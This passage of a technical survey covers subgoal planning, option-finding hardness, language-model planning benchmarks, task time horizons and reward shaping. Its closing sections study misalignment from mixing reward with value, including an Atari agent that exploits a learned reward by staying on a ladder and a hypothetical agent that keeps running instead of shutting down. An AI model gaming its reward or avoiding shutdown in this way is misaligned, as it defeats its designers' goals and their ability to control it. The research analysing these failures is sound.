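An agent that travels only from subgoal to subgoal may miss shorter routes. Lo and colleagues therefore use the subgoals' values only to speed up ordinary learning. They estimate a value Φ(s) for each state from nearby subgoals and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trip, these additions cancel except for the terms from the first and last states, so they don't change which policy is best.

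Lo and colleagues tested planning with subgoals in FourRooms, a small grid with four connected rooms. After one random episode, a basic learner had updated the value of only the last action before the goal, but with subgoals it updated the value of every action it had tried. In a longer test with a stronger learner, the version with subgoals found the shortest path much sooner. However, they supplied the subgoals and trained the models of how to reach them beforehand, so the comparison leaves out much of the work needed to use subgoals. They also found that very badly chosen subgoals could make learning worse.

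Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, plan without using reward. Their planner stores the probability of reaching each subgoal without breaking a constraint, and when it would be reached. In their example, a honey badger must take honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst, and a key opens a door on the way. The planner can reuse its stored predictions when the task changes.

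Ringstrom and Schrater argue that value functions are brittle because they go out of date when the reward or the world changes. The lift example supports the point about reward. But a blocked corridor also makes stored predictions about reachability wrong. Lo and colleagues' agent can also reuse what it knows about routes while still using reward.

### Choosing the subgoals

Finding good subgoals is itself a hard problem. An option is a multi-step action, such as "go from the hall to the lift". Adding options to the ordinary actions lets Bellman's recurrence carry values across several steps in one pass. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) considered options that each start in one particular state and end in another. They proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of these options that makes the recurrence converge within a given number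 of passes, even when actions have fixed results. Minimising the number of passes with a fixed number of options is also NP-hard.

The proof uses set cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection can cover every element. In the corresponding MDP, each element has a state that leads to the states of the sets containing it. Each set's state leads to a copy of itself, and the copy leads to the goal, so the elements are three steps from the goal. An option from a set's state straight to the goal brings all of that set's elements within two steps. So k options are enough for convergence in two passes exactly when k sets cover all the elements. With the sets {1,2,3} and {3,4,5}, two options are enough and one is not.

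Even a set of options close to the smallest is hard to find. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of order log n of the smallest, where n is the size of the input. Jinnai and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P equals NP. When outcomes can be random, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε above 0, unless every problem in NP has a quasipolynomial-time algorithm. With base-2 logarithms, that factor is about 240 for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

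These results assume that the agent already knows what each option does. They also concern tabular MDPs, which a planner can solve in polynomial time without options. Jinnai and colleagues' approximation algorithms take longer than solving the MDP itself, so finding the best way to divide a single task takes more computation than it saves. Subgoals save work when an agent can find adequate ones with little computation or reuse them for many tasks, though choosing the best set for a range of tasks is also NP-hard.

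### Errors that grow with distance

The bound on leaf errors in the previous section used one maximum error for all states, but learned values tend to be less accurate further from the goal. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a simulated combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start.

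In one experiment, one neural network learned to match its own estimate one step ahead, and another learned to match its estimate 64 steps ahead. Both fitted their training targets about equally well, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values. Each of its targets included the error in the next step's estimate, so errors built up with distance from the end of the task. Larger networks and different training settings helped little.

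Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple model to show why subgoals help. An agent on a line has to reach a goal T steps to the right. Its estimate of any distance has a random error whose standard deviation is a fraction σ of that distance. It compares the estimates for its two neighbouring positions and moves to the one that seems closer, so it goes the wrong way with probability

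Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) ),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution.

With T = 100 and σ = 0.1, the neighbours' true distances are 99 and 101. The errors are typically around 10, so the agent goes the wrong way 44% of the time. If it first chooses between subgoals ten steps ahead and ten steps behind, whose distances are 90 and 110, it picks the wrong one only 8% of the time. It then compares its neighbours' distances to the subgoal, which are 9 and 11, and moves away from the subgoal 8% of the time. Overall, it moves away from the goal on about 15% of steps.

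When subgoals are k steps away, the formula uses T/k in place of T for choosing a subgoal, and k in place of T for choosing a step. Errors are still common when T is large. With T = 1,000, the agent goes the wrong way 44% of the time even with the best k, compared with 49% without subgoals. These rates may be too high, because the model treats the errors at neighbouring positions as independent. A neural network often makes similar errors at similar states, and these partly cancel when the states are compared.

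### Results on long robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues' method, DSP, picks a subgoal with a generative network instead of by comparing values. The network, trained on recorded behaviour, proposes a state a fixed number of steps ahead, and a second policy chooses actions to reach it. In the model, DSP beats comparing values only if the network proposes the wrong direction less often than the comparison would.

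They tested DSP on OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent learns from recordings to reach any given goal. The table compares it with HIQL and OTA, two earlier methods that choose subgoals by value, and with the best of three "flat" methods, which use no subgoals. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Best flat method | HIQL | OTA | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-giant (walking through a maze) | 0.0 | 58.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
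| humanoidmaze-giant (the same with a humanoid) | 0.4 | 5.0 | 81.4 | 66.0 |
| scene-play (cube, drawer, window and buttons) | 44.6 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 62.6 |
| puzzle-4x4 (pressing buttons to solve a puzzle) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 27.6 |
| cube-single (moving one cube) | 53.4 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 41.0 |

The flat methods almost never solved the giant mazes, but one of them was best at moving a single cube, where the goal is close. OTA's lead on humanoidmaze-giant shows that choosing subgoals by value can work well if the values are good enough.

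A subgoal has to be both useful and reachable. A setting in DSP controls how strongly the final goal influences the proposed subgoals. On antmaze-giant, raising it from 1 to 3 increased success from 46% to 69%, although the share of subgoals that were valid and reached by the robot fell from 69% to 62%. At 10, the robot reached only 41% of the subgoals, and success fell to 27%.

DSP still accounts for a subgoal's value indirectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, increasing the goal's influence weights subgoals in proportion to a power of their value for reaching that goal. The network takes the goal as an input, so the weighting changes with the goal.

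*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a planner that looks ahead only ten steps. It predicts a series of subgoals from a written instruction and replaces them at every planning step. In Kingdom, a grid world with deadly water, it reached targets at difficulty 10 in 84% of trials, compared with 30% for a policy that imitated recorded actions. It failed when it predicted only the final state, and adding subgoals helped up to about five. It did better on the longer routes when given perfect subgoals computed from the map, so the quality of its own subgoals was limiting its performance. On a cube-moving task, however, imitation did better at the two longest distances, with success rates of 45% and 40% against LAGO's 29% and 11%.

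### Using subgoals only during training

Subgoals can also help an agent learn values without appearing in its plans. If actions have fixed results and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, then V*(s,g) is γ raised to the power d*(s,g), and distances that add become values that multiply:

V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w) V*(w,g).

TRL, the method in *Transitive RL*, learns the value of a long route from the values of its parts. Repeatedly halving a 1,024-step route reaches single steps after ten levels, whereas one-step learning has to pass values along the whole route. Choosing the best subgoal from all states would let one overestimated value spread widely, so TRL considers only states from the same recording.

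*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents DCRL, a method that repeatedly splits a recorded route at its midpoint and trains on the pieces in strict order, shortest first. Reversing this order reduced success on humanoidmaze-giant from 93% to 18%. A second training rule joins pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes.

They compared methods on five of OGBench's hardest tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps per task. SHARSA, from the combination-lock paper, proposes subgoals based on recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest learned value. HIQL and SHARSA use subgoals while acting, and the other methods don't. The figures are again success rates in per cent:

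| Task | One-step learning | Multi-step learning | TRL | DCRL | HIQL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-giant | 3 | 78 | 79 | 93 | 25 | 42 |
| puzzle-4x5 | 19 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 12 | 90 |
| puzzle-4x6 | 13 | 53 | 51 | 87 | 4 | 55 |
| cube-quadruple | 20 | 21 | 0 | 37 | 62 | 74 |
| cube-octuple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 45 | 64 | 21 | 55 |

A trained DCRL agent chooses each action from its stored values for the final goal. Its high scores on the maze and the puzzles show that an agent can handle a long task without aiming for subgoals. But DCRL assumes that actions have fixed results, because when results are random, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

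SHARSA did better on both cube tasks, even though their horizons are shorter than that of humanoidmaze-giant. Park, Frans and colleagues suggest that subgoals can help even when the values are perfect, because a network can more easily learn which action suits each combination of state and goal when the goal is nearby. In their experiments, adding subgoals also improved performance on some tasks for a method that only imitated recorded behaviour and learned no values.

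## Language-model agents on long planning tasks

Language-model agents now complete many long tasks without a separate search program or a table of values. Such an agent can search by writing out alternatives and comparing them before it acts. It can also rely on knowledge it learned in training, such as a familiar procedure. Researchers can measure how much it relies on learned associations by changing the words of a planning problem but not its structure.

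### Renaming the blocks

In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, using actions with names such as "stack" and "unstack". "Mystery" versions replace these names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several replacement vocabularies, including one that uses "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" and another that uses random strings such as "tltezi". The legal moves and the shortest plan stay the same, so an ordinary search program does equally well on both versions. If a language model does worse on the Mystery version, it was getting help from the original words.

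Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues popularised this test in 2023, using tasks with at most five blocks. Language models of that time could not reliably solve even the simplest planning tasks, and renaming made them fail almost completely, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) recall in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave newer models 360 freshly generated tasks of eight kinds, without access to tools. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 steps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved:

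| Model | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (search program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it on the renamed tasks, but it used far more computation.

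Some models have almost closed the gap on the small tasks of the 2023 benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, unaided, solved about 97% of tasks on average across four sets, two of them renamed. But GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided than with the paper's planning system.

Partial renaming has a smaller effect. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 short Blocksworld tasks five times, with a different share of the names replaced each time. It solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all. It never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed and illegal actions as the share of new names grew.

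Renaming affected Gemini 3.1 Pro more than the number of solved tasks shows. The model wrote much more reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). This extra reasoning partly made up for the associations lost through renaming.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro also often recognised a renamed puzzle from its structure, though only in four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because renaming the puzzles lowered the number it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not.

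Solving renamed problems well still doesn't prove that a model searches. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the target stacks from the bottom up. This procedure takes at most four actions per block, or 1,908 for 477 blocks, and never compares alternative plans. It was enough because the test accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan must be optimal.

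### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles of increasing size. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

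One objection was that the original study included River Crossing puzzles with no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The unsolvable cases had six or more actor-agent pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

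The larger puzzle needs less search because its boat holds four. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 trips without ever separating anyone from their partner. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to find a less obvious sequence.

Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair case takes only 11 moves to solve.

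A second objection was that the Hanoi test mainly measured the ability to write out long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models were very accurate when asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The full list has 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models they tested made errors long before running out of room, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks.

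Small random errors could also cause an abrupt collapse. If each move is right with probability p, a language model solves an n-disk puzzle with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.995, it solves 73% of six-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a model of accumulating errors fits the results of a similar Hanoi test, and presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning as the cause.

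Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it chose tokens without randomness. Accumulating errors could still be the cause, because a model can make mistakes without this randomness. The River Crossing failures are harder to explain this way, since a model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.995 would complete 11 moves about 95% of the time.

Newer models also fail as puzzles get larger. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually and that an abrupt fall suggests brittle rules of thumb. But in the Hanoi calculation, accuracy falls abruptly even with a constant error rate per move.

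Other systems get past these limits by changing how the model works through the puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a very large Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) trained small networks from scratch and gave them an external memory. At each step the network reads one stored instruction, such as "move four disks from the first peg to the third", and writes either a move or smaller instructions, so it never has to read the whole history. One version solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, and others solved more than 99% of their Blocksworld tasks.

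These networks complete very long plans by following a learned procedure one step at a time, without searching.

### Planning everything first or one step at a time

A model that works with tools can write a complete plan before acting, or choose each action after seeing the last result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (May 2026). In the first, the model listed all its tool calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed.

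The tasks were about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia. For example, to say whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, an agent must identify the parent company, look up both numbers and compare them. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and the average number of input tokens per question:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step | Tokens, whole plan | Tokens, step by step |
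|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5-mini | 90.1 | 91.2 | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| KQA Pro (database) | Gemini-3-Flash | 90.8 | 87.0 | 16,409 | 77,867 |
| GrailQA (database) | GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 78.2 | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| GrailQA (database) | Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5 | 69.1 | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | GPT-5-mini | 60.5 | 59.3 | 29,062 | 51,442 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 61.5 | 23,911 | 33,917 |

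Planning in advance was about as accurate as working step by step in most cases, although Qwen3 did clearly better step by step on HotpotQA. Planning in advance always used fewer input tokens, because the model didn't have to process the instructions again before every call. It used more output tokens for every model except GPT-5-mini, but output was a much smaller part of the total.

Gemini-3-Flash did worse when it worked step by step than when it planned in advance, partly because it got stuck. On GrailQA, it repeated an identical call in 29.3% of questions when working step by step, compared with 1.9% when planning in advance. On HotpotQA, these rates rose to 66.9% and 13.9% when Otani and colleagues made the Wikipedia search less reliable.

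In these tasks the question largely determines which calls are needed, so most results give the agent no reason to change its plan. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for exploratory tasks. Their comparison doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans, because a model that outputs one call at a time may already have worked out the later ones.

### Where long tasks break down

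In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues examined more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's horizon as the smallest number of actions that completes it, which is close to H in the theorems. Finding and buying headphones for under $200, for instance, has a horizon of eight, even if an agent takes more actions.

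When tasks were lengthened by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks, agents' success fell sharply beyond a certain point in all four areas. Agents on websites reached that point after very few additions, while those working with operating systems and databases could handle more.

Some of this decline occurs because the agent has more tasks to complete. If an agent completes each of five independent tasks 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time. The types of failure are therefore more informative than the success rates.

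A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 40. About 72.5% of failures came from misreading the environment or the instructions, planning badly, or building on earlier mistakes. The rest came from false assumptions, limited memory and forgetting. Errors in choosing or ordering subgoals were especially important. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data. In another, an agent told to shop for new products later added a refurbished one, although the instruction was still in its input.

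### Task length in human hours

The evaluation organisation METR measures agents by how long their tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times people on software tasks, runs each model about eight times per task, and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve has the form

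P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success declines. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which describes the data as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Horizons have doubled roughly every 129 days since 2023. The table has no figures for newer frontier models, so it probably understates what the best agents can do. But reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, so the longest horizons are somewhat inflated.

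The hours a person needs for a task don't measure its horizon H. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes H, the number of decisions a task requires, from a time horizon, which describes what a particular system can do. For the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, H is over a million, yet a person could write a program to solve it within minutes. Conversely, an expert may spend a day finding an error that takes one line to fix. Hours also don't measure how many states are possible or how much of the state is hidden.

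Models depend heavily on the work they do during a task. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models that must answer without first writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 and similar models then have a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon isn't directly comparable with METR's, which is based on software tasks. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that agents need written reasoning, tools and feedback, as well as stored knowledge, to complete day-long tasks.

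### Why success on day-long tasks is compatible with the theorems

The hardness theorems concern worst cases, whereas METR measures how often an agent succeeds on a sample of tasks that people can finish. These tasks usually have structure that an agent can exploit. For example, a programmer can divide the work into parts, run tests that show which parts are wrong, and undo a bad change. Hard cases such as the formula game and the hidden-leaf tree give little or no such feedback.

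None of these experiments shows directly whether a model stores values for subgoals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro puts every block on the table, it reaches an intermediate state that helps in any Blocksworld task. It might do this because it has learned to assign that state a high value, because it has memorized a procedure, or because it has computed that the plan will succeed. All three would produce the same moves. Researchers could penalize moves to the table and see whether the model still clears the stacks first, but either a stored value or a memorized procedure could make it continue. Telling them apart would also require measuring what the network computes when it chooses a move.

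## Rewarding means when lookahead is short

An agent that can't search to the end of a task needs another way to choose between intermediate states. It can use stored values for those states, which leaves its aim unchanged. A designer could instead give the agent a new aim by changing its internal reward, the reward it is built to maximise, so that it is rewarded directly for reaching an intermediate state. In the sense used here, an agent wants a means for its own sake if it receives internal reward for the means whatever happens afterwards. The difficulty of planning shows that an agent needs some shortcut, but the shortcut doesn't have to be a reward.

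### A bird looking for worms

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a limited agent does better with a reward that differs from its designer's. In their first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change rows only on the left. One worm lies at a dead end. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two dead ends. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

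The bird sees the whole grid and learns from experience what its actions do. It plans to a fixed depth of 0 to 9 steps and gives the leaves of its search tree a value of zero. The longest trip between dead ends takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward counts on the eighth. A bird that looks eight steps ahead can therefore always find the reward, and it eats a worm about every 6.3 steps. A bird that looks three steps ahead usually finds only zeros and chooses at random.

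Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird an internal reward with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately earns no novelty reward, while an action last taken 20 steps ago earns 95% of the maximum. For each depth, they searched for how to weight the two parts so that the bird ate the most worms.

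At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so its reward makes no difference. At depth 8 and above, the designer's reward already produces the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the best internal reward helps a great deal. With it, the bird sometimes does at least as well as one that uses the designer's reward and looks two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from an internal reward of its own, and that the gain shrinks as agents become less limited.

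### Limits other than depth

In the second experiment, the bird can search to any depth, but it can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's square. It also treats what it currently sees as the complete state, so it can't remember which dead ends it has already checked.

| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
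| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded planner with belief states | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's reward did far worse than chance, probably because it kept returning to the place where it had once found a worm. The next worm always appears somewhere else and stays there until the bird eats it. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating.

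Exploring is a means of finding worms, so rewarding it does count as rewarding a means. But the reward is for doing something the bird hasn't done lately, not for reaching a subgoal such as the end of a corridor. The belief-state planner also checks the dead ends, without any reward for novelty, because it can calculate the value of the information.

Two further experiments used birds whose model of the world was wrong in one place. In one, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept walking in and out of the room and ate 0.0138 worms per step. With a reward that penalised places where the bird's predictions failed, it walked around the room instead of through it and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the maximum of 0.0903 for that route.

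Only the last experiment rewarded progress towards a goal. A two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line at height 0.5, and the best internal reward found was about h − 0.1 per step, where h is the height of the tip. In principle, an arm that balanced its tip at 0.4 could earn 0.3 per step for ever without finishing. The reward worked anyway, presumably because the learner never balanced there. Sorg and colleagues also chose rewards by how quickly the arm finished, so their search would not have selected a reward that kept the arm hovering.

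### Storing worth without rewarding it

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance to the reward without changing which policy is best. Their method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Lo and colleagues used this method to speed up learning with subgoals.

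To prove that it is safe, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected reward from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, the same proof works for a task that always ends, if Φ is zero in the final state.

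Now let Φ be V*. The expected reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that looks one step ahead, with zeros at the leaves, therefore acts optimally. For the parcel robot, with γ = 0.9, V*(hall) = 7.56 and V*(storeroom) = 10, the new rewards are:

- drive from the hall: −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.56) − 7.56 = 0
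- wait in the hall: 0.9 × 7.56 − 7.56 = −0.76
- grab in the storeroom: 10 − 10 = 0
- wait in the storeroom: 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1

The robot drives to the storeroom and grabs the parcel. It has no reason to wait there, because each step of waiting subtracts 1 from its reward.

A plain bonus for progress has no such safeguard. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of positions, where each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, riding one position forward and one back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat this for ever. A potential that rises by 3 per position also takes away 3 for each move back, so the same two moves earn −2, as they did without the bonus. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for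 driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change not of this form, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some MDP. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task.

A potential works much like a prior belief about value. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its initial value estimates. Experience can therefore correct a bad potential, just as it corrects a bad initial estimate.

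### Noisy search

The birds in the first experiment had zeros at the leaves of their search trees, so the experiment didn't compare internal rewards with stored values. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, a follow-up by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, made that comparison. Plans are ranked the same whether potentials are added to the reward or the same numbers are added at the leaves. If short lookahead is a planner's only limit, putting V* at the leaves corrects for it completely, and no internal reward can do better.

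Other errors in the search change this result. Sorg and colleagues tested a sparse sampling planner, with only two draws per action, in small mazes that had pits and where a fifth of moves slipped sideways. A freely designed reward led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth tested and did better than leaf values, including values tuned for that planner. With V* at the leaves, looking one step ahead worked better than looking three, because a deeper tree contains more sampling errors. Monte Carlo tree search gave similar results in mazes without slips.

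A reward can depend on the states and actions along a path, where sampling errors arise, while a leaf value depends only on where the path ends. A planner with a noisy search can therefore benefit from a reward that differs from its designer's, even with perfect leaf values. A separate procedure, rather than the agent's own planning, produced these rewards by adjusting them step by step to increase the designer's reward.

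### Staying at the means for ever

Rewarding a state in proportion to its value can lead to the worst possible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with an example that has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it reaches the means state with a small probability ε at each step. The means state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the end state, where it earns a large reward M before returning to the common state. The agent aims for the highest average reward per step.

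Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps per round in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

With no discount, the value of a state measures how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts there instead of in the common state. Starting at the means saves 100 steps of waiting, each worth 0.97, so its value is 97.06. The value of the end is 99.03. Now suppose the agent's reward is 95% true reward and 5% value:

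| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| End | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

Under the mixed reward, a full round earns 103.85 in 102 steps, or 1.02 per step. Staying at the means earns 3.90 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

In this example, the agent stays at the means if value makes up more than about 2% of the mix. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed share β, however small, the agent stays at the means if M is large enough and ε small enough. An M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3 are sufficient, according to the proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

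The same values do no harm as potentials, because the added reward is then the change in value. An agent that stays at the means gets no added reward, so it still receives −1 per step. Over a full round the changes are 97.06, 1.97 and −99.03, which add up to zero. The mixed reward instead adds a share of the state's whole value again at every step. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes the general error of adding up instrumental value across events, which can count the same good more than once because instrumental value depends on what happens later.

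Short lookahead doesn't cause the failure. An agent at the means that looks one state ahead moves on, because moving on earns 99.95 and staying earns 3.90. An agent that looks two states ahead stays, because staying for one step and then moving on earns 103.85, while moving on at once earns 99.95. At the next step, the same calculation makes it stay again. With the true reward, an agent that looks two states ahead moves on at once.

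Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions under which mixing reward and value is dangerous:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They expect the problem to occur in many environments that meet both conditions, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also think an exact mixture of reward and value is unlikely in practice.

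### Rewards learned from human choices

The mixing in this example comes from the way people teach the agent. In a common method, a person repeatedly chooses between two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to the choices as if the person compared only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues assume that the person also considers how promising the final state is.

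Suppose each clip shows a single move, and both clips in a pair start from the same state. The starting reward is the same for both, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two final states. To match these choices, the program has to give the two states rewards that differ by as much as their values do. With unlimited data and enough pairs to connect all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the means whenever M exceeds about 1.01. The end is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every case where the agent should pursue it. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

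Marklund and colleagues see signs of this in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can reach the real goal only once, but it can stay on the ladder for any length of time.

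They also give a hypothetical example in which a person wants an agent to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may keep running to take more of them.

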